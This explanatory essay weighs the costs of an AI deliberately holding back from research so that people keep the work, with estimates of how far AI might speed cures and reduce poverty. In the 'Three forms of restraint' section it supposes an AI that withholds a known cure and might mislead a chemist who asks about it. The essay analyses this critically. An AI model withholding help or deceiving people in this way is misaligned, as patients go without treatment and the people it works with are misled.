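# The welfare cost of keeping progress at human pace when AI could cure disease and end poverty faster

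## What does it mean for AI to hold back so that people keep the work?

Artificial intelligence already does parts of the work of science, and some research groups are trying to build systems that could do all of it. Such systems might find cures for diseases, or ways to end poverty, years or decades before human researchers would. Some people would still want an AI to leave important work of this kind to humans, even if everyone had good reason to trust it, because they think it matters that people do the work themselves. Restraint here means that an AI deliberately forgoes or delays something useful it could do so that people keep the work. Restraint makes people who are ill or poor wait longer for help. The disagreement is about how much harm that delay does and whether anything people keep could justify it.

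The question came up in public in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Speakers on a panel about AI for science described plans to replace human researchers throughout the scientific process. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, protested. A panellist asked whether he would really give up a faster cure for cancer. Togelius answered that he would, if getting the cure faster meant that people could never do science again.

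Togelius later explained his reasons on his blog. The room was full of researchers, many of them young, who had gone into science because they love it and who get much of their sense of meaning from it. A system that does all the research would take that away from them. He also thinks humanity should be in charge of its own progress, which is a matter of agency, or people's capacity to shape their own lives and shared future through their own choices and efforts. Finally, he argues that human scientists are already making progress against cancer and will eventually cure it, so full automation would only bring the date forward.

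If automation only brings a cure forward, as in that last argument, then refusing it delays the cure, and disease kills tens of millions of people a year in the meantime. Togelius's answer therefore depends on how long the delay is, which he did not estimate, and on how much people would lose. He was weighing a faster cure against the end of science as a human activity, a loss he takes to be permanent. His answer does not commit him to accepting the same delay so that scientists can keep a slightly larger share of the work.

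This is why Togelius separates strong automation, which makes people redundant in a field, from weak automation, which gives them AI as a tool but leaves them in roles that make a real difference to the result. He objects only to strong automation. NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* summarises his worry as one about systems that read the scientific literature and generate hypotheses, but those tasks could be either kind of automation. A program that reads ten thousand papers and proposes forty hypotheses still leaves a biologist to decide which are worth a year of her laboratory's time. If the program also picks the hypothesis, designs the experiment and interprets the result, it is hard to say what the biologist contributes.

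Some researchers aim for the strong kind. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that scientists have so far mostly used AI for narrow tasks they define in advance, such as predicting how proteins fold. He says of his own project, "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist." His group's system, the AI Scientist, wrote a paper without human involvement, and the paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Clune considers the paper mediocre. One mediocre workshop paper doesn't make any scientist redundant, so the AI Scientist is much better evidence of what its builders want than of how soon they will achieve it.

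### Three forms of restraint

Togelius was asking people who build such systems not to aim at replacing scientists. Restraint becomes an issue later, once someone has built a system that could do the work and the system, its developer, or a law has to determine how much of the work it does. The system can hold back in three ways, which differ in what people lose and in how anyone could tell it was holding back.

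An AI could hold back by withholding an answer it already has. Suppose it discovers, while working on something else, which compound would cure most pancreatic cancers, and leaves the discovery to a laboratory that is six years away from making it. The harm is then close to certain, because patients the compound would have saved will die during those six years as a result of the AI's silence. Withholding is also difficult to do honestly. If a chemist on the project asks whether the compound is worth testing, the AI can refuse to say, which reveals that there is something to know, or it can mislead her. Her role is also odd, since she makes a real difference to the result only because the AI has arranged for her to.

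The AI may instead be able to find a cure but not look for one. No one is then withholding a known cure, so the harm depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If a search would have had an even chance of bringing a cure ten years sooner, not searching delays the cure by five years on average. That estimate depends on a guess about what the AI could have done, which may be far too high or too low. Many people would find this easier to accept than withholding a known cure, because failing to look for something is an ordinary part of life. But if the search would have succeeded, the distinction makes little difference to the patient.

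Or the AI may help, but only as fast as people can lead. An AI that could plan and analyse a thousand experiments in a week might instead propose twenty, explain them, and wait while the team argues about which to run and works out what the results mean. The delay is shorter when the team understands quickly or the AI explains well. This form is the closest of the three to weak automation. It is also the hardest to measure from outside, because a slow project with an AI on it looks much like any other slow project.

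An AI is not holding back if it only assists because it can do no more, or if it is waiting for the results of a clinical trial. A reader who commented on *The costs of caution*, a blog post about slowing AI development, pointed out that researchers designed the Covid vaccine very quickly, but testing, making and distributing it took far longer. A trial needs time to show whether patients survive, even if the AI does all it can. Restraint in one step delays a cure only if the other steps have to wait for it.

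### Restraint compared with delay for safety

In the 2026 debate over the pace of AI, almost everyone who wants to go slower wants to because AI may be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent the time making AI systems behave as intended. His critics on the cautious side want more time for the same purpose. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* his view that a full pause was infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

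A safety delay, which slows AI to reduce its risks, can look to a patient just like holding back so that people keep the work. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that sharply raises her risk of cancer. At 35, weeks after surgeons had removed her ovaries, she wrote in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a 2026 essay in The Atlantic, that she was hoping for delays in creating the kind of AI that might cure it. Like Togelius, she would accept a later cure, but for different reasons. According to the summary in AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she thinks that the broader risks of rushing are large and that AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh them. Neither reason would apply to a system that was both safe and able to cure cancer next year.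 Togelius's objection would still apply, and would if anything be stronger, because such a system would leave scientists even less to do.

Supporters of delaying AI for safety face the same challenge as Togelius, and some of them concede that it is a strong one. When people called for a moratorium on AI development, Josh Cason objected on Twitter that anyone with a terminal illness in the family could not wait. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper took the objection seriously in *The costs of caution*, a 2023 post on their blog Planned Obsolescence. They note that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent. The post is in the first person, and its writer had grandparents in their nineties whose best chance of living more than a few more years might have been faster AI. The writer still favoured slowing down, because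 the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. According to a footnote, this judgement assumes little progress on learning to build AI systems safely.

The footnote matters a great deal for restraint. Suppose the progress has happened and the AI is safe. Delay would still mean deaths, but the risk of catastrophe, which was the whole argument for delay, would be gone. Anyone who still wants the AI to hold back can appeal only to the work that people keep and whatever makes that work valuable. A reader's comment under the same post compared caution about AI to the ethics of drug trials, which everyone accepts although slower testing means that some patients miss a treatment. The comparison is fair for a safety delay, because regulators slow a trial to protect patients from a bad drug. It doesn't support a delay meant to preserve people's work, because nobody slows a trial so that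 the investigators can go on enjoying it.

In practice people mix the two kinds of reason. A laboratory might keep human scientists involved because somebody has to be able to check the AI's results, which is a safety reason even though it preserves roles. Conversely, Amodei's essay combines an argument about risk with the idea that society must have a say in how AI is used and needs time for public deliberation. Part of that idea would still apply if the technology were proven harmless, since people can want a say in changes that do them no harm. A reason is one for restraint if it would still hold when the AI was known to do the work safely and well.

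### How to measure what waiting costs

The number of lives lost by holding AI back depends on the counterfactual, which here is the date when people would have found the cure without AI. One reader's comment on *The costs of caution* imagined that an AI as capable as human experts arrives in 2035 and brings a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. If that AI stayed out of cancer research, the cure would come 160 years later. If human researchers would have found the cure in 2060, the same restraint would delay it by 20 years, and a patient who fell ill in 2070 would have the cure either way. Estimates of the delay can therefore differ eightfold even among people who agree about the AI.

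When cancer would be cured depends on what counts as a cure. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, asks whether it means that the disease can never come back, or that after five years survivors are doing as well as people who never had it. Localised breast cancer already has a five-year survival rate of nearly 100 per cent, against about a third once it has spread, so better early detection alone would deliver a good part of a "cure" well before a single breakthrough. The comparison should therefore be between gradual improvement with AI and gradual improvement at human pace, and the gap may be wide for some cancers and almost nothing for others.

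Researchers often count life-years instead of deaths, because a cure postpones death by very different amounts for a child and for a man of 94. One life-year is a year of life for one person. A woman who dies of cancer at 50 and would otherwise have lived to 80 loses 30 life-years. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also weights each year by how healthy it is, with full health counted as 1. If the woman would have spent those 30 years in health rated at 0.8, she loses 24 QALYs. QALYs can also measure the benefit of a treatment that saves no lives. Raising the health of a patient with chronic pain from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years is worth 2 QALYs.

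Poverty and the loss of a career do not fit easily into either measure, but the WELLBY can count both. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a rise in income moves each member of a family of four from 4 to 5 for three years, the gain is 12 WELLBYs. If a chemist falls from 8 to 6 for ten years after a machine takes over her research, she loses 20. The WELLBY is attractive in this debate because it can put the patient, the poor household and the displaced scientist on one scale. But it measures only how satisfied people feel. A population that was perfectly content to let machines do all its science would lose no WELLBYs, even if Togelius is right that humanity should direct its own progress.

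Economists compare benefits that arrive at different times using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. At 3 per cent a year, 100 life-years saved twenty years from now count as about 55 today; at zero they count as 100. The choice of rate is contested, especially for health, since it is not obvious why a year of someone's life should matter less because it comes later. Over long delays, the rate can matter more than everything else in the comparison. Viewed from 2040 at 3 per cent, a life-year saved in 2200 counts for less than a hundredth of one saved immediately.

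## How much sooner could AI bring cures?

About 61 million people died in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death*, updated on 2 October 2026. That is about 167,000 deaths a day. The Global Burden of Disease study, which uses its own methods, puts the total at 60.1 million, as Down To Earth's *Non-communicable diseases surge* reports. Faster research could have saved only some of these people, because many died of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat.

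Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries killed the most people in WHO's estimates, about 9.5 million. It was followed by stroke (6.8 million), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (3.6 million), pneumonia and similar infections (2.7 million) and dementia (2.1 million), according to *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Lung cancers killed 1.8 million people and diarrhoeal diseases 1.5 million, according to Nairametrics' *WHO says these 10 diseases claimed 33 million lives in one year* (2026). All cancers together kill almost 10 million people a year, more than this form of heart disease, but the ranking lists them separately by organ.

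Children under five account for about one in twelve deaths, but a much larger share of the life-years lost. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns. In *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, newborn disorders caused the loss of more life-years worldwide than any other cause in every year since 1990 except 2021, when Covid-19 overtook them.

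The total number of deaths is more reliable than the breakdown by cause. In WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths have meaningful information about their cause. Statisticians estimate the causes of the rest from surveys, partial records and models.

### Which deaths could faster discovery prevent?

WHO sorts deaths by disease, so any breakdown by what would have saved the patient is a rough estimate. Dementia is the clearest example of a disease that needs a new discovery. No drug stops it, and deaths from it have tripled since 2000. Most cancers that have spread through the body also need new discoveries.

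By contrast, clean water, soap and a rotavirus vaccine can already prevent much diarrhoea, and most of the people it kills die because these things did not reach them. WHO says that proven, low-cost care could prevent most deaths of children under five. Treatments also fail to reach patients in rich countries. The notes to Demsas's debate on AI and cancer cite evidence that modern hepatitis C drugs cure 95 per cent of the patients who take them, but that about two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If AI had found those drugs ten years earlier, it would not have helped patients who never receive them.

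Heart disease and stroke, which together kill over 16 million people a year, are the hardest to classify. Népszava reports that between 2000 and 2023, deaths from heart disease in high-income countries fell by 18 per cent and deaths from stroke by 26 per cent, thanks to control of blood pressure and cholesterol, less smoking and quicker emergency care. Many people in poorer countries get a diagnosis and medicine late. Existing care could therefore prevent a large share of these deaths, but not all, because a well-treated man of 85 can still have a fatal heart attack.

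Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, cause 74 per cent of deaths, or about 45 million a year. Injuries and violence cause over four million, and the remaining 11.5 million or so come from infections, childbirth, the first weeks of life and malnutrition. If existing care could have prevented three-quarters of those 11.5 million deaths and a third of the noncommunicable deaths, then about 24 million people a year die because they do not get care that already exists, and about 33 million die of something nobody can yet treat well enough. If existing care could prevent half of the noncommunicable deaths, the second figure falls to about 25 million. These shares are rough assumptions, but only very different ones would change the conclusion that slower discovery can be fully responsible for only about half of all deaths.

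Faster discovery can also remove some of the barriers that keep treatments from patients. A vaccine that works in one dose and needs no refrigeration can reach villages that today's vaccines miss. Discovery could produce a cheaper way to make CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer and can cost more than $400,000.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats all deaths, which he puts at 170,000 a day, as a harm of not developing superintelligence. He supposes that such an AI could find therapies that reverse ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If he is right, even a fatal heart attack at 85 happens for lack of a discovery, and delay adds to the deaths from nearly every disease.

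### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of how fast AI could make these discoveries is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It predicts that AI could compress the progress human biologists would make in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work for weeks without help and can run as millions of copies. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that would profit from such discoveries. He calls his predictions guesses and says that all of them could easily be wrong.

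He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the immune system of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Most such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some discoveries build on earlier ones and experiments take time.

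The CRISPR example is persuasive, but partly because we now know that CRISPR was useful. Biologists in those 25 years also knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere, and greater intelligence would have saved that time only if it could have picked CRISPR out from the others. Some scientists may make discovery after discovery because they are more skilled, but it may also be because successful scientists get the best laboratories.

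Amodei lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and human studies can take years.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
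- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get round.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these bottlenecks in time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader thought he was still too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks could not be sped up or avoided.

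Amodei thinks people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI, because cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, the death rate would halve in about 34 years and fall by nearly four-fifths by 2100, but the 95 per cent reduction he thinks possible with AI would take almost 150 years. AI could therefore save much more time on the last and hardest cases than on the first half of the gain.

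Amodei's forecast assumes strong automation. He describes AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", rather than a tool for analysing data. People might still carry out experiments, but the AI would tell them which ones to do, much as the head of a laboratory tells her graduate students. Anyone who accepts his forecast of 5 to 10 years and also wants scientists to keep their roles has to explain how both could happen.

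### From an idea to a patient

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein that drives the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and refine it until it is potent and safe enough to test in animals. Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 checks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred, and phase 3 compares the drug with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug.

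The times below for laboratory work come from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Steven Paul and colleagues, 2010), which used the drug industry's own data. The times for trials and approval are averages published in 2021 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group.

| Step | Typical time | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | No fixed length; sometimes decades | Potentially a great deal |
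| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | A great deal |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | Predict some failures in advance |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Speed up planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Find suitable patients sooner; choose better drugs to test |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | The same, but patients still need time to respond |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Prepare and check documents |
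| Roll-out | Months to decades | Cut manufacturing costs; little about clinics or budgets |

Once researchers have a target, a drug takes about 16 years to reach patients. If an AI could do all the laboratory work and animal tests overnight, patients would still have to wait the remaining 10.5 years.

In drug development, AI already helps most with finding a suitable molecule. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, so chemists can see whether a drug has somewhere to attach. Other programs predict whether a compound will be toxic, using companies' large libraries of compounds with known effects on people. Targets, the proteins a drug acts on, are harder. Researchers have tried for decades to make drugs against c-Myc and p53, two proteins central to many cancers. The notes to Demsas's debate include an estimate that about 85 per cent of proteins have no usable place for a drug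 to act.

A drug that works takes sixteen years, but most drugs fail. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei, says that only about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. It also points out that a drug's chance of success and a trial's speed are separate problems. Every failure sends researchers back to look for another molecule or another target, and this has usually happened several times for a disease that still has no cure. An AI that was better at choosing what to test could bring a cure forward by decades even if no trial ran any faster. But Asimov Press also notes that an AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, to learn to choose well. Its choices would then improve only as fast as people could run those trials.

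### Would trials still take years?

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a very large study to distinguish that gain from chance. Detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many patients, which supports his view. He points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks very good drugs could go from start to finish in about a year.

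Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks Covid is a misleading example of how fast medicine can advance. In a 2026 podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that people who caught the virus showed symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so researchers soon learned whether a vaccine worked. Cancer and Alzheimer's disease develop over decades, and most trials need to follow patients for five or six years. Scientists had also been working on the vaccine technology for more than ten years before the pandemic.

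Amodei and Javorsky are each right about some diseases. Most patients with pancreatic cancer that has spread die within a year or so, so a small trial would quickly show if a drug cured nearly all of them. But if a pill prevented dementia in healthy 55-year-olds, a trial couldn't show the benefit until people who weren't taking it started to fall ill, however well it worked. The only way to know sooner is to find an early sign in the blood or on a scan that reliably predicts the disease, and the two agree on this. Amodei says that progress against ageing depends on finding such signs, and Javorsky thinks AI could find them in data like those of the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

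Bostrom's simplest model leaves out the time that drug trials take. It assumes that death rates drop as soon as people successfully launch a superintelligence, though he acknowledges that the real process would be more gradual. If the model included trials, death rates would not start to fall until the first new drugs had passed them. His estimates of the harm from delay are therefore best read as upper limits, at least for the first years.

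### What else the critics say

Javorsky argues more broadly that medicine is held back by the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives rather than by a lack of intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises this argument from her essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*. She argues that by some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. Universities also train more scientists than they have laboratory benches for. If more knowledge and more scientists haven't produced more cures, she sees little reason to expect that more intelligence will.

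This is evidence against the view that any extra thinking speeds up medicine, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument. A count of published knowledge is a very poor guide to how many people could have seen what CRISPR was for. If experiments are scarce, choosing the right ones becomes more valuable, and a better scientist, human or not, would help with that.

Her point about patients is stronger. AI can design thousands of new molecules, but the number of patients to test them on is limited. More than 90 per cent of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in people, so most of the promising molecules would fail too, while competing for the same volunteers. An AI that only designed molecules faster would increase that competition.

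Financial incentives can stop a drug that has passed every scientific test. Javorsky describes new antibiotics, some found with AI, that looked good in trials but never finished the approval process. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so companies cannot earn enough from them. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, agrees with much of this, particularly her objection to the idea that technology alone will solve the problem.

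Javorsky also notes that companies are spending $540 billion on AI in 2026, about 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. She thinks part of that money would save more lives if it went to data collection, basic science and smaller tools made for medicine. Her argument is about whether to build a superintelligence, and has no bearing on whether an existing AI that could find cures should hold back.

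*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy paper, raises a more general doubt. It argues that intelligence comes in many kinds, as bats and chimpanzees show, and that being better at one kind needn't help with another. An AI with every kind might solve any solvable problem, but the paper says nobody knows how to build one, and its answers might come too late. The paper also argues that enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would solve a problem such as poverty. This is a reasonable objection to vague promises, but it is weaker against Amodei, who does explain how. Much of the paper's evidence about what AI cannot do also comes from work published between 2018 and 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

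### What trials of AI-found drugs have shown

The AI drug discovery company Insilico Medicine used its software to choose a target protein, TNIK, and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico says that getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests took about 18 months, a third of the usual time.

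In 2025 Insilico's researchers and their colleagues reported a phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* that gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, on average, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, because the disease normally only gets worse, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. Insilico took 18 months to find the molecule, which it chose in early 2021, and then more than four years to learn that it might work. The large trials are still to come.

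Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, tested REC-994 as a treatment for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug appeared safe, and scans showed possible signs that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters. Results from patients who took it longer didn't confirm this, and Recursion stopped developing the drug in 2025.

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 per cent passed phase 2, roughly the same as other drugs, though only ten or so had reached that phase. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, while phase 2 is the first real test of whether its target matters to the disease. On these small numbers, AI has improved the design of molecules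 but not yet the choice of targets.

AI can reach patients sooner through screening than through new drugs. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, those whose radiologists used AI to help read mammograms had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no worse than the usual method, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Screening with AI is also weak automation, since radiologists still read the images.

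It is harder to say how many years AI saved than to say that it helped. AlphaFold solved a problem that had defeated researchers for decades, but it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists around the world had spent decades working out. The breakthrough needed both the program and the collection, so nobody can say how many years each one saved. AI played a much smaller part in a story publicised by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, about a man who had treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT didn't make the vaccine, but according to Demsas it helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques. That may have been worth a great deal to him, but it is far from discovering a treatment. Any claim that AI brought a cure forward by ten years depends on what people would have done without it, which no trial can test.

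### Three estimates of the years gained

The estimates below are for a disease that has no good treatment today. They measure time from the day an AI exists that could do the research safely and well.

The fast estimate uses Amodei's figure of progress running ten times as fast. An advance that people would have made in 50 years then arrives in 5, a gain of 45 years, and one due in 10 years arrives in one, a gain of 9. Averaged over a century of advances spread evenly in time, the gain is about 45 years. This would require trials as short as Amodei hopes, and probably a way to predict a drug's effects before anyone takes it.

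For a middle estimate, suppose people would need three attempts to find a cure, and the first two drugs fail at the end of phase 2. With the times given above, a failed attempt takes about 11.4 years and a successful one 16, so the cure arrives after almost 39 years. If an AI cut the laboratory work and animal tests to one year and chose drugs well enough that only one attempt failed, while trials took as long as they do now, the cure would arrive after about 18 years, or about 20 years sooner. Companies often run several attempts side by side, which would shorten the timetable without AI and reduce the gain to perhaps 10 or 15 years.

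The slow estimate assumes that AI speeds up laboratory work but is no better than people at choosing which drugs to test, as phase 2 results so far suggest. AI would then save about four and a half years on each attempt to develop a drug. Even that may be an overestimate for diseases where patients are scarce or trials have to run for decades.

The middle estimate fits most untreatable diseases best. Amodei's mechanism is plausible enough that a gain of under five years looks too pessimistic for an AI that is better than the best scientists. But the fast estimate requires several of the limits he describes to give way at once, and the trials so far show no sign that the wait for results in humans is about to shrink.

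All three estimates assume an AI that could run the research without people. Kelsey Piper, Demsas's opponent in the debate, argued that language models are good at tasks where someone can check the answer, and that curing cancer is full of tasks where no one can. As long as that holds, the fastest team available includes a biologist who judges which results to believe, and leaving that judgement to her loses almost no time. But a laboratory that refused to use AI at all, including AlphaFold, would lose significant time. Restraint starts to delay cures by years when an AI could choose the target and design the trials better without the biologist, and she keeps that work anyway.

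## Would AI end poverty sooner?

Poverty is a large part of why millions of people die without care that already exists. Faster cures would do little for them unless AI also made them or their countries richer. How much AI could reduce poverty depends on why people are still poor.

About 811 million people, one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for local prices. A woman in Malawi is below that line if she consumes less each day than $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021.

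Until June 2025 the World Bank's international poverty line was $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. Our World in Data explains that the Bank then raised the line, while better surveys showed that many households in poorer countries consumed more than statisticians had thought. The higher line had the larger effect, so the count rose even though nobody had become poorer. The United Nations' *End poverty in all its forms everywhere* estimates the 2025 count at 808 million people under the new method and 677 million under the old one. New surveys can also change the count by tens of millions. Adding one from Pakistan led the World Bank (2026) to raise its estimate for the surrounding region by 21 million in its March update.

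According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, 2.3 billion people lived below the $3 line in 1990, and growth in East and South Asia caused most of the decline since then. That decline has stopped, and the share of people in extreme poverty is now the same as in 2019. The World Bank projects that, at the growth rates of the past decade, both the share and the number will be higher in 2030 than today. The United Nations' *No poverty* is slightly more hopeful, forecasting about 9 per cent in 2030, but it starts from an earlier estimate and leaves out the recent crisis in the Middle East.

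Mahler (2026) calculates in *Extreme Poverty* that if every country stays on its present path, the share of people in extreme poverty will rise to about 15 per cent by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. One reason is that poor countries' populations are growing five times as fast as those of other countries.

Progress against cancer would continue without AI, but on present trends extreme poverty is not on course to end.

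### Growth and transfers

People leave extreme poverty when their own incomes rise or when somebody gives them the money they lack. Dividing 70 by the yearly growth rate in per cent gives roughly the number of years a steadily rising income takes to double (the rule of 70). At 2 per cent a year, that is 35 years.

To reach $3 a day, someone living on $2 must raise her income by half, which takes a little under three-fifths of the doubling time. Someone living on $1 must triple his, which takes about 1.6 doubling times.

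| Yearly growth in the person's income | Years to double | Years from $2 to $3 | Years from $1 to $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 | about 20 | about 55 |
| 5 per cent | 14 | about 8 | about 22 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | about 4 | about 11 |

An AI that raised growth from 2 to 5 per cent would bring forward the first person's escape from poverty by about 12 years and the second person's by about 33. Going from 5 to 10 per cent would save them only another 4 and 11 years. Most of the gain comes from getting a stagnant country to grow at all, and growth has been hardest to start in those countries.

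The growth rates in the table are for a poor person's income, which can grow more slowly than the national economy. Where the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, as it nearly does in the poorest countries, an economy growing at 5 per cent raises income per head by only about 2.5 per cent, and at that rate income takes 16 years to rise from $2 to $3. The richest households may also take more than their share of the growth. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites a United Nations calculation from 2021 that in 24 countries even 7 per cent growth would not end extreme poverty by 2030.

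Transfers could work much faster. If officials knew what every household consumed, they could give each poor family exactly enough to reach the poverty line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would cost about 0.08 per cent of world GDP a year. But no government knows what every household consumes. Surveys of living standards typically reach at most one person in 10,000, and if officials asked people about their income before paying them, many would have a reason to understate it.

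Sahoo and colleagues therefore estimated the cost using only what a government could realistically find out. They used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, to train programs to predict need from facts that officials can check, such as what a house is made of. The programs then set each household's payment to make the total shortfall below the poverty line as small as the budget allowed. Cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times what it would cost with perfect knowledge, because some of the money goes to families who need less than they get, or nothing. It is still about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone in those countries an amount equal to the poverty line.

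The estimated cost for the whole world is $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world GDP. In the first version of the paper, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated about 0.3 per cent using data from only 23 countries, so adding data has barely changed the result. Spending that much would still leave about 80 million people below the poverty line.

These totals use the old poverty line of $2.15 a day. With the $3 line, the cost in the 34 countries rises by 64 per cent, to $347 billion. If it rose by the same proportion elsewhere, the world total would be about $500 billion a year, a little under half a per cent of world GDP. That is more than twice the foreign aid that rich countries gave in 2023, and about a fifth of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

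### Why poverty continues when the world could pay to end it

If half a per cent of world income would almost end extreme poverty, a shortage of money is not the reason it persists. Part of the reason is weak political will. In a survey that Sahoo and colleagues reproduce, nearly three-quarters of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of their country's GDP as aid to governments in poor countries. But respondents could support aid without having to pay for it. The United Nations reports that government grants for reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent in 2024, to $19.1 billion, or 0.02 per cent of the donors' national income.

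The payments would cost the 34 countries an average of 16 per cent of GDP. Sahoo and colleagues think many of these countries could contribute substantially but few could pay for everything. Changing foreign money on that scale into local currency could push up a country's exchange rate and make its exports more expensive. But the paper also cites a large experiment in rural Kenya in which village economies grew by about $2.50 for every dollar transferred into them.

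Delivering cash is cheap where the systems for it exist. Registering a household typically costs $1 to $3, and payment companies charge up to about 3 per cent of the amount sent. Delivery is far harder during a war. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but 10 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. Seven, including Sudan, Yemen and Haiti, suffer from all three. Even if an AI designed an excellent cash programme for Sudan, people would still have to run it there.

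AI could make transfers cheaper by working out who is poor. In principle this could save up to three-quarters of the money, the difference between the realistic cost and the cost with perfect knowledge. Attempts so far have achieved much less. In Togo, Sahoo and colleagues found that basing payments on satellite images alone cost 18 per cent more than using household surveys, though adding the images to the surveys saved 6 per cent. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says an attempt in Bangladesh to identify poor people from mobile phone data is not yet a solution.

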